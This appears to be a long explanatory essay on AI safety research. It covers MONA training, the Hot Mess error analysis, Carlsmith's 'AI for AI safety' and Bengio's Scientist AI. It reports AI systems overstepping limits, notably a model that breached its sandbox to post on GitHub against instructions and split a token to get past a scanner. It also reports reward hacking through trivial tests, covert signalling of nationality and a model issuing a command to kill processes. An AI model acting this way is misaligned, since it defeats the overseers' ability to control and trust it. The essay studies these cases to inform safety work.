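Here *r*ᵢ is the immediate reward, *t* is the last step, and *A*ᵢ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this judgment without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose an AI runs the freezer in a food warehouse. It first decides where to put the thermometer and then how hard to run the cooling. The second step earns 10 points if the thermometer reads below −18 degrees, minus the cost of electricity. Both training methods also use the overseer's score for the first step.

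| Place for the thermometer | Overseer's score | Reward for the second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle shelf | 5 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 9 |
| Beside the cold-air vent | 4 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 13 |

The overseer slightly prefers the middle shelf because thermometers usually go there, and does not suspect a problem with the vent. Ordinary training favours the higher total, so the AI learns to put the thermometer beside the vent, cool the room very little and let the food thaw. MONA compares only 5 with 4, so the AI learns to use the shelf. It can then get a low reading in the second step only by freezing the food.

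To prevent the trick under ordinary training, the overseer would have to score the vent more than 5 points below the shelf, which only someone who understood the trick would do. Under MONA, scoring the vent even slightly below the shelf is enough. If the overseer had no preference, training would not push the AI either way, and it might still choose the vent by chance. If the overseer liked the vent better, MONA would teach the AI to use it.

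Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to influence the current state and rewards but not later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. The proof traces how an action can affect the rewards that training counts, and MONA doesn't count later rewards. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, for instance by arguing persuasively for the vent, so MONA can't prevent flattery or any other trick that takes only one step.

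### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback. The first two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024, on two-step tasks.

In the coding experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training produced correct tests that were far too easy, often all with the same answer. For example, if a program is supposed to recognize isosceles triangles and every test uses an isosceles triangle, a program that always answers "true" will pass. The model trained this way earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

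In the loan experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used its rewrite to accept or reject the loan. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the applicant had $355 a year left after expenses. When she was Welsh, the model described her finances favourably, and when she was English, it warned that her margin was extremely low. Changing the stated nationality changed the ordinary model's decisions but not the MONA model's, which scored about as well as possible without that information.

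This experiment is weaker evidence that monitoring teaches models to hide things. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid nationality. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention it before this training.

A simple simulated agent on a grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera's view could push in both boxes and score twice. The agent gained 1 point per box and lost 0.01 points per move, so blocking the camera raised its total score if doing so took fewer than 100 extra moves.

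In the grid, the researchers also varied the training horizon and the quality of the overseer's foresight. With perfect foresight, an agent trained one step at a time did the job properly, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With poor foresight, the one-step agent sometimes failed to do the job at all. With a somewhat longer horizon, the agent performed well again and did not learn to block the camera, even when the foresight was very noisy.

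In all three settings, the reward that agents lost under MONA was reward the designers never wanted them to earn. The experiments therefore show that MONA can improve safety, but they barely test how much useful performance it sacrifices. That loss would appear in tasks where ordinary training finds long-term strategies that are good but hard for an overseer to recognize. A fourth experiment, with two agents bidding against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't produce the stable collusion the researchers expected, so there was none for MONA to prevent.

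### When the overseer's foresight is enough

MONA moves the planning from the learner to the overseer, so its performance depends on how well the overseer can judge a step in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces an optimal agent if the approval equals the reward that an optimal agent would go on to earn. They also prove that if the approval equals the reward that some expert would go on to earn, MONA produces an agent at least as good as that expert.

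Chess illustrates the second result. Suppose that before each move, a player could learn how well a certain master would do from each position the player could move to. By always choosing the best position, the player would do at least as well as the master, and better wherever the master would have chosen a worse move. MONA, unlike pure imitation, can therefore surpass the overseer. But the theorem assumes we know exactly how well the expert would do, whereas a real overseer has to guess.

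Developers could get better judgments by using information about actual outcomes, but this gradually brings back the original problem. At the safest end of the range, the overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. Under a looser rule, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be right in many cases, the overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the AI carries on. At the other extreme they describe, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer lets the AI finish and bases approval on the result.

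The MONA paper tested one intermediate option in its loan task. A fixed copy of the model finished each application, and the outcome served as the approval for the rewrite. The MONA model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the fixed copy to make decisions that scored better. A prediction market could fail in the same way. If traders noticed the hidden signal, they would forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the rewrite without knowing why the forecast was high.

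Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that overseers see the simulated results of an AI's advice before rating it. This makes overseers harder to flatter, but it also gives the AI a reason to manipulate the results. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this proposal, but they would not base approval on results and would use other methods against flattery.

The capability premise of the tradeoff argument requires plans that people could not find themselves. MONA can teach some of these, because recognizing a good step is usually easier than thinking of one. It can hardly teach a plan whose value nobody sees until it has worked. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would have scored that move low. Under MONA, overseers only have to judge whether a step looks useful, whereas the vetting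 of plans that Yudkowsky rejected would require them to foresee every effect. They can therefore approve a step whose harmful effects they missed.

Each step also has to be small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, or the AI can complete a whole trick within a single step. A step in a formal proof can be millions of lines long because the proof checker's kernel checks all of it, but even one sentence of an email to a stranger may be too much for an overseer to judge accurately.

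In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the models of that time, because developers could still notice and correct reward hacking.

### A model that kept trying

By mid-2026, misbehavior had become harder to notice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

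In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had been told to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. A sandbox blocked outside access. The model spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox, found one and published its result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

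This kind of persistence is dangerous even if nothing else about the model changes. Suppose each minute of trying has a 1% chance of revealing a flaw. A model that gives up after five minutes finds one about 5% of the time, while a model that tries for an hour finds one about 45% of the time. A five-minute test would make the second model look almost as safe as the first.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the server that graded them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. It openly said it was doing this to get around the scanner. Controls that approve or block one action at a time can miss such a plan, because each action may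 look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from these incidents. It also added a monitor that checks the whole run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it could on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI gives no counts. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

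Run length explains these failures better than task length does. A single long task gave the model a reason to continue, but the harm came from the number of attempts it made and from sequences of actions that no single check could detect. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training this model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. Some of the misconduct may therefore have happened because the model forgot a rule, although it clearly remembered the scanner when it explained how it was evading it.

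The training horizon may have contributed. Farquhar and colleagues described a very similar hypothetical case, in which an agent learns to compress malicious code so that a scanner won't recognize it. Ordinary training rewards that step when the rest of the plan succeeds. MONA would reward it only if it looked useful to an overseer in its own right, and disguising a password rarely looks useful. OpenAI does not say how it trained the model, so this remains a guess. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's new monitor, which can stop a bad run. If developers also used its verdicts to reward whole runs, the model could learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding misconduct.

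### Wrong goals or random errors

The split token shows a model pursuing the wrong course steadily and with some skill. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how typical this is. When AI models fail at long problems, they may be consistently pursuing a wrong goal or just making inconsistent mistakes. To tell these apart, the researchers gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error into two parts:

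error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, which is bias² plus variance. If the right answer is 0 and a model always answers 3, the bias² is 9, the variance is 0 and the error-incoherence is 0%. If it answers 3 half the time and −3 half the time, the bias² is 0, the variance is 9 and the error-incoherence is 100%. If it answers 1 or 5 equally often, the bias² is 9, the variance is 4 and the error-incoherence is about 31%.

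The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Problems that take longer are usually harder, which could have explained this, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the *same* problem. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

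Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors became more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they stayed about as incoherent or became more so, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to move toward it steadily.

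Averaging several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts. If three quarters of a model's error is variance, averaging four attempts reduces variance to 43% of the remaining error, and averaging 32 reduces it to below 9%. This works for answering questions but not for actions like sending an email, because an agent can't send 32 versions and average the results.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements support this for tasks like the ones they used, but three things limit how far the conclusion applies to the dangers discussed above.

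Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 5 to 0.5 and variance falls from 5 to 1.5, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%.

The measure also counts rare misconduct as incoherent even when each instance is purposeful. Suppose a model deliberately deceives its user in one run out of five. If deception counts as 1 and honesty as 0, the bias² is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, so the error-incoherence is 80%. For any failure that either happens or doesn't, the error-incoherence is 1 minus the failure rate. AISI's replays, in which Mythos 5 continued its attack every time, would therefore score 0%. This can't explain the trend with length, because models usually fail more often on longer tasks, which by itself would lower the figure. But a high score doesn't rule out occasional coherent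 plots.

Most importantly, the tasks had good scorers. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks rewarded roughly the right thing, and they worry that bias will come to dominate as models improve where training rewards the wrong thing. In the MONA coding experiment, for example, the reward ignored how much the tests covered, and ordinary training led the model to exploit that gap consistently.

Models also seem to have become much steadier since 2025, judging by METR's figures. If a model has a constant chance of making a task-ruining mistake for each hour the task would take a human, a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes implies a chance of about 26% per hour, and a 40-hour horizon implies about 1.7%. The models that Hägele and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their errors over a given length may be a poor guide to those of today's models. A steadier model fails less often by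 accident and can also carry a harmful plan further.

### Danger and capability in each sense

The four senses of time horizon contribute differently to danger and capability:

| Time horizon | Contribution to capability | Contribution to danger |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | Measures how difficult a well-specified task the model can complete | Indirect: the same skill can carry out a longer harmful plan |
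| Run length | Lets the model keep trying on hard problems | More attempts to get past each barrier, and more random errors |
| Training horizon | Teaches strategies that overseers can't foresee | Rewards moves that corrupt later measurements |
| Span of concern | None of these results required a long one | A long one could give the model a reason to seek lasting control, but these studies did not measure it |

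Developers can vary the training horizon and the length of a run independently. A model trained with MONA could run for a week on a task that would take a person a year, provided an overseer could judge each step in training. A longer run would still give the model more chances to find a flaw in its sandbox, so a short training horizon doesn't remove the need to monitor long runs. A model that runs for only a minute, on the other hand, may have learned from rewards that arrived a hundred steps after the actions that led to them.

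The span of concern, meaning how far ahead a model cares about outcomes, is the hardest of the four to control because developers don't set it directly. A short training horizon removes one reason for a model to care about the distant future, but the model has already learned from human text, which describes many people who plan for decades. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with an established character might pursue tricks that its training never rewarded, and they cite Ngo's 2020 argument that a model trained on short-term rewards could still learn to plan on its own.

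## Automating safety research: what the transformative work requires

Making AI safe is one candidate for transformative work. An AI that did this well would help people find ways to train, test and monitor stronger systems before somebody built a dangerous one, and it would not have to destroy anyone's GPUs.

Automating safety research requires broad knowledge, probably a lot of search power, and the ability to finish tasks that would take a skilled person weeks or months. It doesn't obviously require a long span of concern, and nobody knows how far the good ideas are from the human prior. People mainly disagree about how much autonomy it requires.

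### Alignment or nanotechnology

In their 2021 dialogue, Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that one possible pivotal act was to have an AI make progress on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would be operating in extremely dangerous regimes, and that its owners should use it for something else first. He thought designing nanotechnology was lethally dangerous, but less dangerous than writing AI code or modelling human psychology in great detail, both of which alignment research would involve.

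This ranking makes sense if danger depends on what the system has to think about as well as how hard the problem is. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain it, since designing molecular machines is very hard. Yudkowsky worries that solving some problems makes dangerous strategies easy to find, so his reply relies mainly on breadth of knowledge, combined with search power.

Suppose, with invented numbers, a system reliably finds plans that take up to 40 bits of selection. If it knows only about nanotechnology, the easiest plan for escaping its owners takes 60 bits, which makes such plans about a million times too rare for it to find. If it also knows how people and AI systems work, the easiest plan takes 30 bits. Its search power is the same in both cases, but the extra knowledge lets it find an escape plan. Requiring the system to stop for approval would help only if people could recognize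 such a plan.

AI models now write AI code. The OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox was looking for a faster way to train a small language model, but it got out through persistence, and nothing suggests that its knowledge of AI training made the escape possible. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's ranking, because he was thinking of stronger systems. He thought an AI with the general ability of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, and he worried more about one at Einstein's level.

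Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed why science might be more dangerous to automate than theorem-proving. People have to understand and judge scientific results, whereas a machine can check a formal proof. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world and usually has to design experiments, which means searching for actions with particular consequences. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI would be less dangerous if it only analysed data it did not help collect, such as results from a particle collider that others had built and run, but he knew of no pivotal act that needs only this kind of analysis.

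Ngo thought a system could have a little ability to plan in the world, depending on its training. He imagined an AI that runs experiments well for a few days but loses track of what it is doing after a week or a month. Yudkowsky considered such limits an obvious precaution but did not think they would be enough. He recalled that Transformer-XL, an early language model, trained on passages of about 380 tokens and still worked on passages of about 4,000. Leading models have since learned to work for days, so a developer who wants an AI researcher with this limit now has to impose it deliberately.

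Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on how little anyone knows. Ngo expected an AI as good as Einstein at science to be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world, because evolution hardly optimized human brains for science. Yudkowsky granted this in a broad sense but said that people overestimate the gap when they don't know what the two abilities have in common. Ngo replied that ignorance also makes people lump separate abilities together, and Yudkowsky agreed. For example, someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that anything able to see can also hear. Since ignorance can bias people in either direction, recognizing these biases doesn't settle how wide the gap is.

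### The sweet spot

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues for "AI for AI safety". AI could help make more capable systems safe, measure and forecast risks, and restrain development when necessary, for example by making it easier to verify that countries are keeping an agreement. These improvements could come from very many small contributions, none of them pivotal on its own.

Automating safety research is a partial answer to the claim that there is no "pivotal weak act". One argument for that claim is that people could carry out a weak act today without an AI. But AI systems might be able to do a great deal of safety research in one year that would take people 50, even if no single step is beyond human ability. That speed and quantity would matter if someone were about to build a dangerous system.

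Carlsmith's plan works best in a "sweet spot", where AI systems can radically improve safety work if people manage to draw that ability out, but can't disempower humanity given our countermeasures. The tradeoff argument implies that there is no sweet spot. Under Carlsmith's definition, its size depends partly on what people do, because better countermeasures widen it without any change to the AI. People could secure more of the world's software, watch for rogue AI systems or prepare defences against engineered diseases, and AI could help with all of these. Carlsmith uses the term "spicy zone" for the range beyond the sweet spot, where AI systems could disempower humanity and people have to rely on them not to.

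He is unsure whether we will benefit from a sweet spot. By the time AI systems can help enough, they may already be able to take over despite the countermeasures. AI progress may pass through the sweet spot too quickly for anyone to use it. Even with enough time, people may fail to get useful work out of the systems, or may not realize they are in the sweet spot.

Carlsmith treats capability as a single scale. In the comments, John Wentworth called this an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. The simplification matters for the sweet spot because safety research requires knowledge and search, while taking over the world also requires some way to act in it. A model without network access could be in the sweet spot even if an identical copy with a budget and an internet connection is outside it.

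Carlsmith considers three objections central, and they involve different quantities:

- *Evaluation failures.* People may be unable to judge safety research well enough to get good work from AI systems that could do it. More search power then makes things worse, because it finds proposals that only look good. METR's staff could at least tell that the evaluations AI models designed for them were useless.
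- *Differential sabotage.* AI systems that seek power may deliberately do worse at safety research than at other work. Such a system would need a span of concern that extends beyond the task. Poor evaluation would make the sabotage easier.
- *Dangerous rogue options.* Systems that are capable and empowered enough to help may also be able to disempower humanity. This is the tradeoff argument itself, and the word "empowered" makes it partly about autonomy.

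Some critics think the plan has its steps in the wrong order. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that people must solve alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively, so they can't rely on AI to solve it. According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders would rather enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the enhanced humans. The objection is strong if useful AI systems must be agents with goals, but weaker if a system without goals could do much of the alignment work.

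### Knowledge without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building an AI system called Scientist AI. They think an AI can escape human control only if it combines intelligence, goals and ways to act in the world. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would do nothing except give probabilities. It would therefore have broad knowledge and a lot of search power but almost no autonomy.

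It has two parts. A *world model* generates causal theories from data. An *inference machine*, a neural network, answers questions by estimating how probable each answer is, averaged over the theories. Each theory's weight in the average is its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the data, and the prior halves with each extra bit needed to describe the theory.

Suppose people in a village fall ill. One theory is that the well water caused it, and another is that spoiled grain did. The grain theory takes 3 more bits to describe but makes the observed pattern of illness 16 times as likely, so it ends up with twice the weight of the well theory (16 / 2³ = 2). Someone asks whether a glass of water from the well will make them ill. The chance is 40% under the well theory and 1% under the grain theory, so the weighted average is about 14%. A system that used only the grain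 theory would answer 1%, and people would drink the water.

Scientist AI also treats human writing differently than a language model does. When a text contains the claim that a well is clean, a language model learns to make similar claims, whereas Scientist AI records that someone made the claim and separately estimates whether it is true. Because the system explains human behaviour rather than imitating it, we could infer little about its safety from its distance from the human prior.

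In research, the system would propose theories and then suggest experiments to distinguish them. Suppose two theories are equally likely, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. An experiment removes none of it if both theories predict the same result. If the result would be positive 90% of the time under one theory and 10% under the other, the experiment removes 0.53 bits on average. A separate network would learn to suggest informative experiments, people would carry them out or simulate them, and the results would become new data.

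Until experiments begin, the system resembles Yudkowsky's analyst of collider data, because it learns only from a fixed collection. When it designs experiments, it again searches for actions with particular consequences. It now scores experiments by the information they would yield, and the most informative one may hurt people or interfere with the source of the data. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have a second copy of Scientist AI reject dangerous experiments, and would define the set of allowed experiments to exclude tampering.

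They also want to use it to find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. An untrusted agent might hide back doors in the code it proposed for its successor. A system that truly had no goals would have no reason to do this, which would answer Carlsmith's worry about sabotage.

### Answers that change events

Even a system that only answers questions affects the world, because people act on its answers. Suppose a widely trusted AI says that a bank has a 90% chance of failing. Customers withdraw their money, and banks in that position fail 90% of the time. If the AI had said 5%, customers would have left their money in the bank, and the chance would have been 5%. Both forecasts are accurate, so aiming only at accuracy doesn't determine which one the system gives. A system that tried to be accurate over the long term would have a worse incentive, because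 it could improve its score by making the world more predictable.

As precautions, the system in the 2025 proposal keeps no memory between questions, and a second copy can block an answer that would do harm. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. That question has only one correct answer, but the forecast may not hold for a bank whose customers will read it, because they may act on it.

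*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter training rule, under which developers may never reward the predictor, or choose between versions of it, because of what its answers bring about in the world. This shortens the training horizon more than MONA does, since MONA still rewards an action's immediate results. If several forecasts would each come true if issued, a separate program chooses among them by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm. The predictor's answers still influence events, but people can inspect the criteria used to choose among them.

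Training could also produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The 2026 paper proves a limit on this:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If we sort untrained predictors into groups with about the same training error, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

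The proof takes a few lines, and its value depends on two numbers that nobody can calculate directly. To show why *R* might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that monitors a mental-health chatbot. The predictor might have to misjudge 100 crucial moments for each of 100 users before the chatbot could seriously harm them all. If each error had a 1% chance and all 10,000 were independent, the probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

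Without independence, *R* could be far larger. If one untrained predictor in a million is dangerous because a single flaw makes it underrate this kind of harm everywhere, then *R* is at least one in a million. Such a broad flaw is realistic, since training language models on insecure code has made them misbehave in unrelated areas. The paper argues that broad errors would usually change the training error too, which puts the flawed predictor in a different group. That helps if training then moves away from that group, but *R* covers every group, including this one.

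LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no tradeoff between accuracy and safety. Even if this conclusion is right, it does not refute the tradeoff argument, because an accurate predictor may not be enough for transformative work. The paper's safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

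### Tools and agents

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems limited to computation will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents that act and learn on their own. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, and that companies want agents because their customers do. *Tools want to become agents* warns that if an owner asks a tool AI for the best possible plan, that plan may well give the AI a larger role, because the AI is one of the most useful resources the owner has.

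These arguments are partly about learning and partly about competition. On learning, both sides can cite game-playing programs. AlphaZero became superhuman by making moves and learning from the results, which supports Gwern's argument. Bengio and colleagues emphasize that the rules of Go fit on a page, so AlphaGo could practise on simulated games. Their Scientist AI would similarly learn to answer questions from data that its own world model generated. But they concede that this approach has generally worked less well when the program also has to learn the rules, as it would for the real world.

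On action, they reply that the part that acts can be separate from the part that predicts. A person or an auditable program could search databases, run code and pass the results to the predictor. The whole system would then have some autonomy, while the predictor would have almost none. But the safety case would no longer apply if developers trained the predictor on the effects of its own actions. Users could also turn the predictor into an agent by asking it what to do next, carrying out its answer and reporting the result.

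The argument from competition is harder to answer, because a company may prefer an agent even if a safe predictor exists. The argument is weaker when the predictor serves as a guardrail, since the company can then use both. According to the 2025 proposal, the guardrail would need to be at least as capable as the agent it checked, so Scientist AI would have to keep up with the leading agents.

It is too early to tell whether it can. The 2026 paper lists requirements for separating claims from facts in the training data but does not give a finished method. LawZero now describes a design in which one part generates ideas and a neutral estimator checks them. In late July 2026, LawZero announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components at scale.

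### What limits the speed of research

Ordinary AI models already do some of the work of safety research. Carlsmith mentions models that score other models' outputs during training, label what neurons in a network do, monitor chains of thought for reward hacking, and pick out transcripts in which a model only pretends to be aligned. These jobs need little autonomy, because the AI only returns a score or a label.

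Large programming projects are different. Suppose one engineer supervises an AI that translates a 500,000-line program into another programming language in ten days, or 50,000 lines a day. Reading one day's output at one line per second would take almost 14 hours, so the engineer could hardly check every change before the AI went on.

Approval of each step would therefore be the limiting factor, so the AI would need autonomy to work at this speed. It would need little freedom outside the project, since translating a program doesn't require writing to strangers or spending money. Safety researchers could use the same arrangement to build monitoring tools or run experiments on small models. But success at translation would be little evidence of how much search power safety research needs, because the old program already specifies what the new one should do, while a new idea about alignment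 has no such specification.

Carlsmith also imagines AI systems that automate the whole process by proposing and criticizing new ideas, choosing and running experiments, and interpreting the results. Speeding up one of these stages helps only until another stage limits the pace of the work.

If testing takes half of a project's time and AI speeds up only the other half, the project can go at most twice as fast, however much search power the AI has. More autonomy might help by letting AI systems run the tests themselves, but only where a reliable test exists.

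A lack of reliable tests may hold back safety research more than slow testing does. Many of its experiments run entirely on computers, so agents can carry them out quickly. But when AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less, it could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from the models recognizing the test. Running the same scenarios more times would not have separated the two explanations.

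Research on making AI more capable often has a much better score to work with, such as pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. An AI system that changes the training method can use the loss to check whether the change helped, without waiting for a person's judgment.

A faster fall in the loss would not by itself show which quantity had been limiting progress. AI systems with more search power might have found better training methods, or agents with more autonomy might have run more experiments. People might also have had better ideas or used more computing power. Faster progress would fit both sides of the argument about tools and agents, because a base model is a pure predictor, but agents might have done much of the work of improving it.

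The difference in scores supports Carlsmith's practical worry that AI may be able to automate capabilities research well before safety research. Suppose a sweet spot would last three and a half years at the old pace of AI progress, but AI makes capabilities research seven times as fast, so the sweet spot lasts only six months. If AI also doubled the speed of safety research, those six months would yield one year's worth of safety work at the old pace. Safety research would have to speed up sevenfold to yield the original three and a half years' worth, and much of it would still have to wait for people to judge the results.

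Developers could also slow capabilities research. Carlsmith points out that if they can hold back only for a limited time, a pause inside the sweet spot is more useful than an earlier one, because AI can do safety work during it. But he does not think this settles when to pause, because early restraint may make later restraint easier. He also finds it reasonable to doubt people who push ahead quickly while promising to stop at the last moment.
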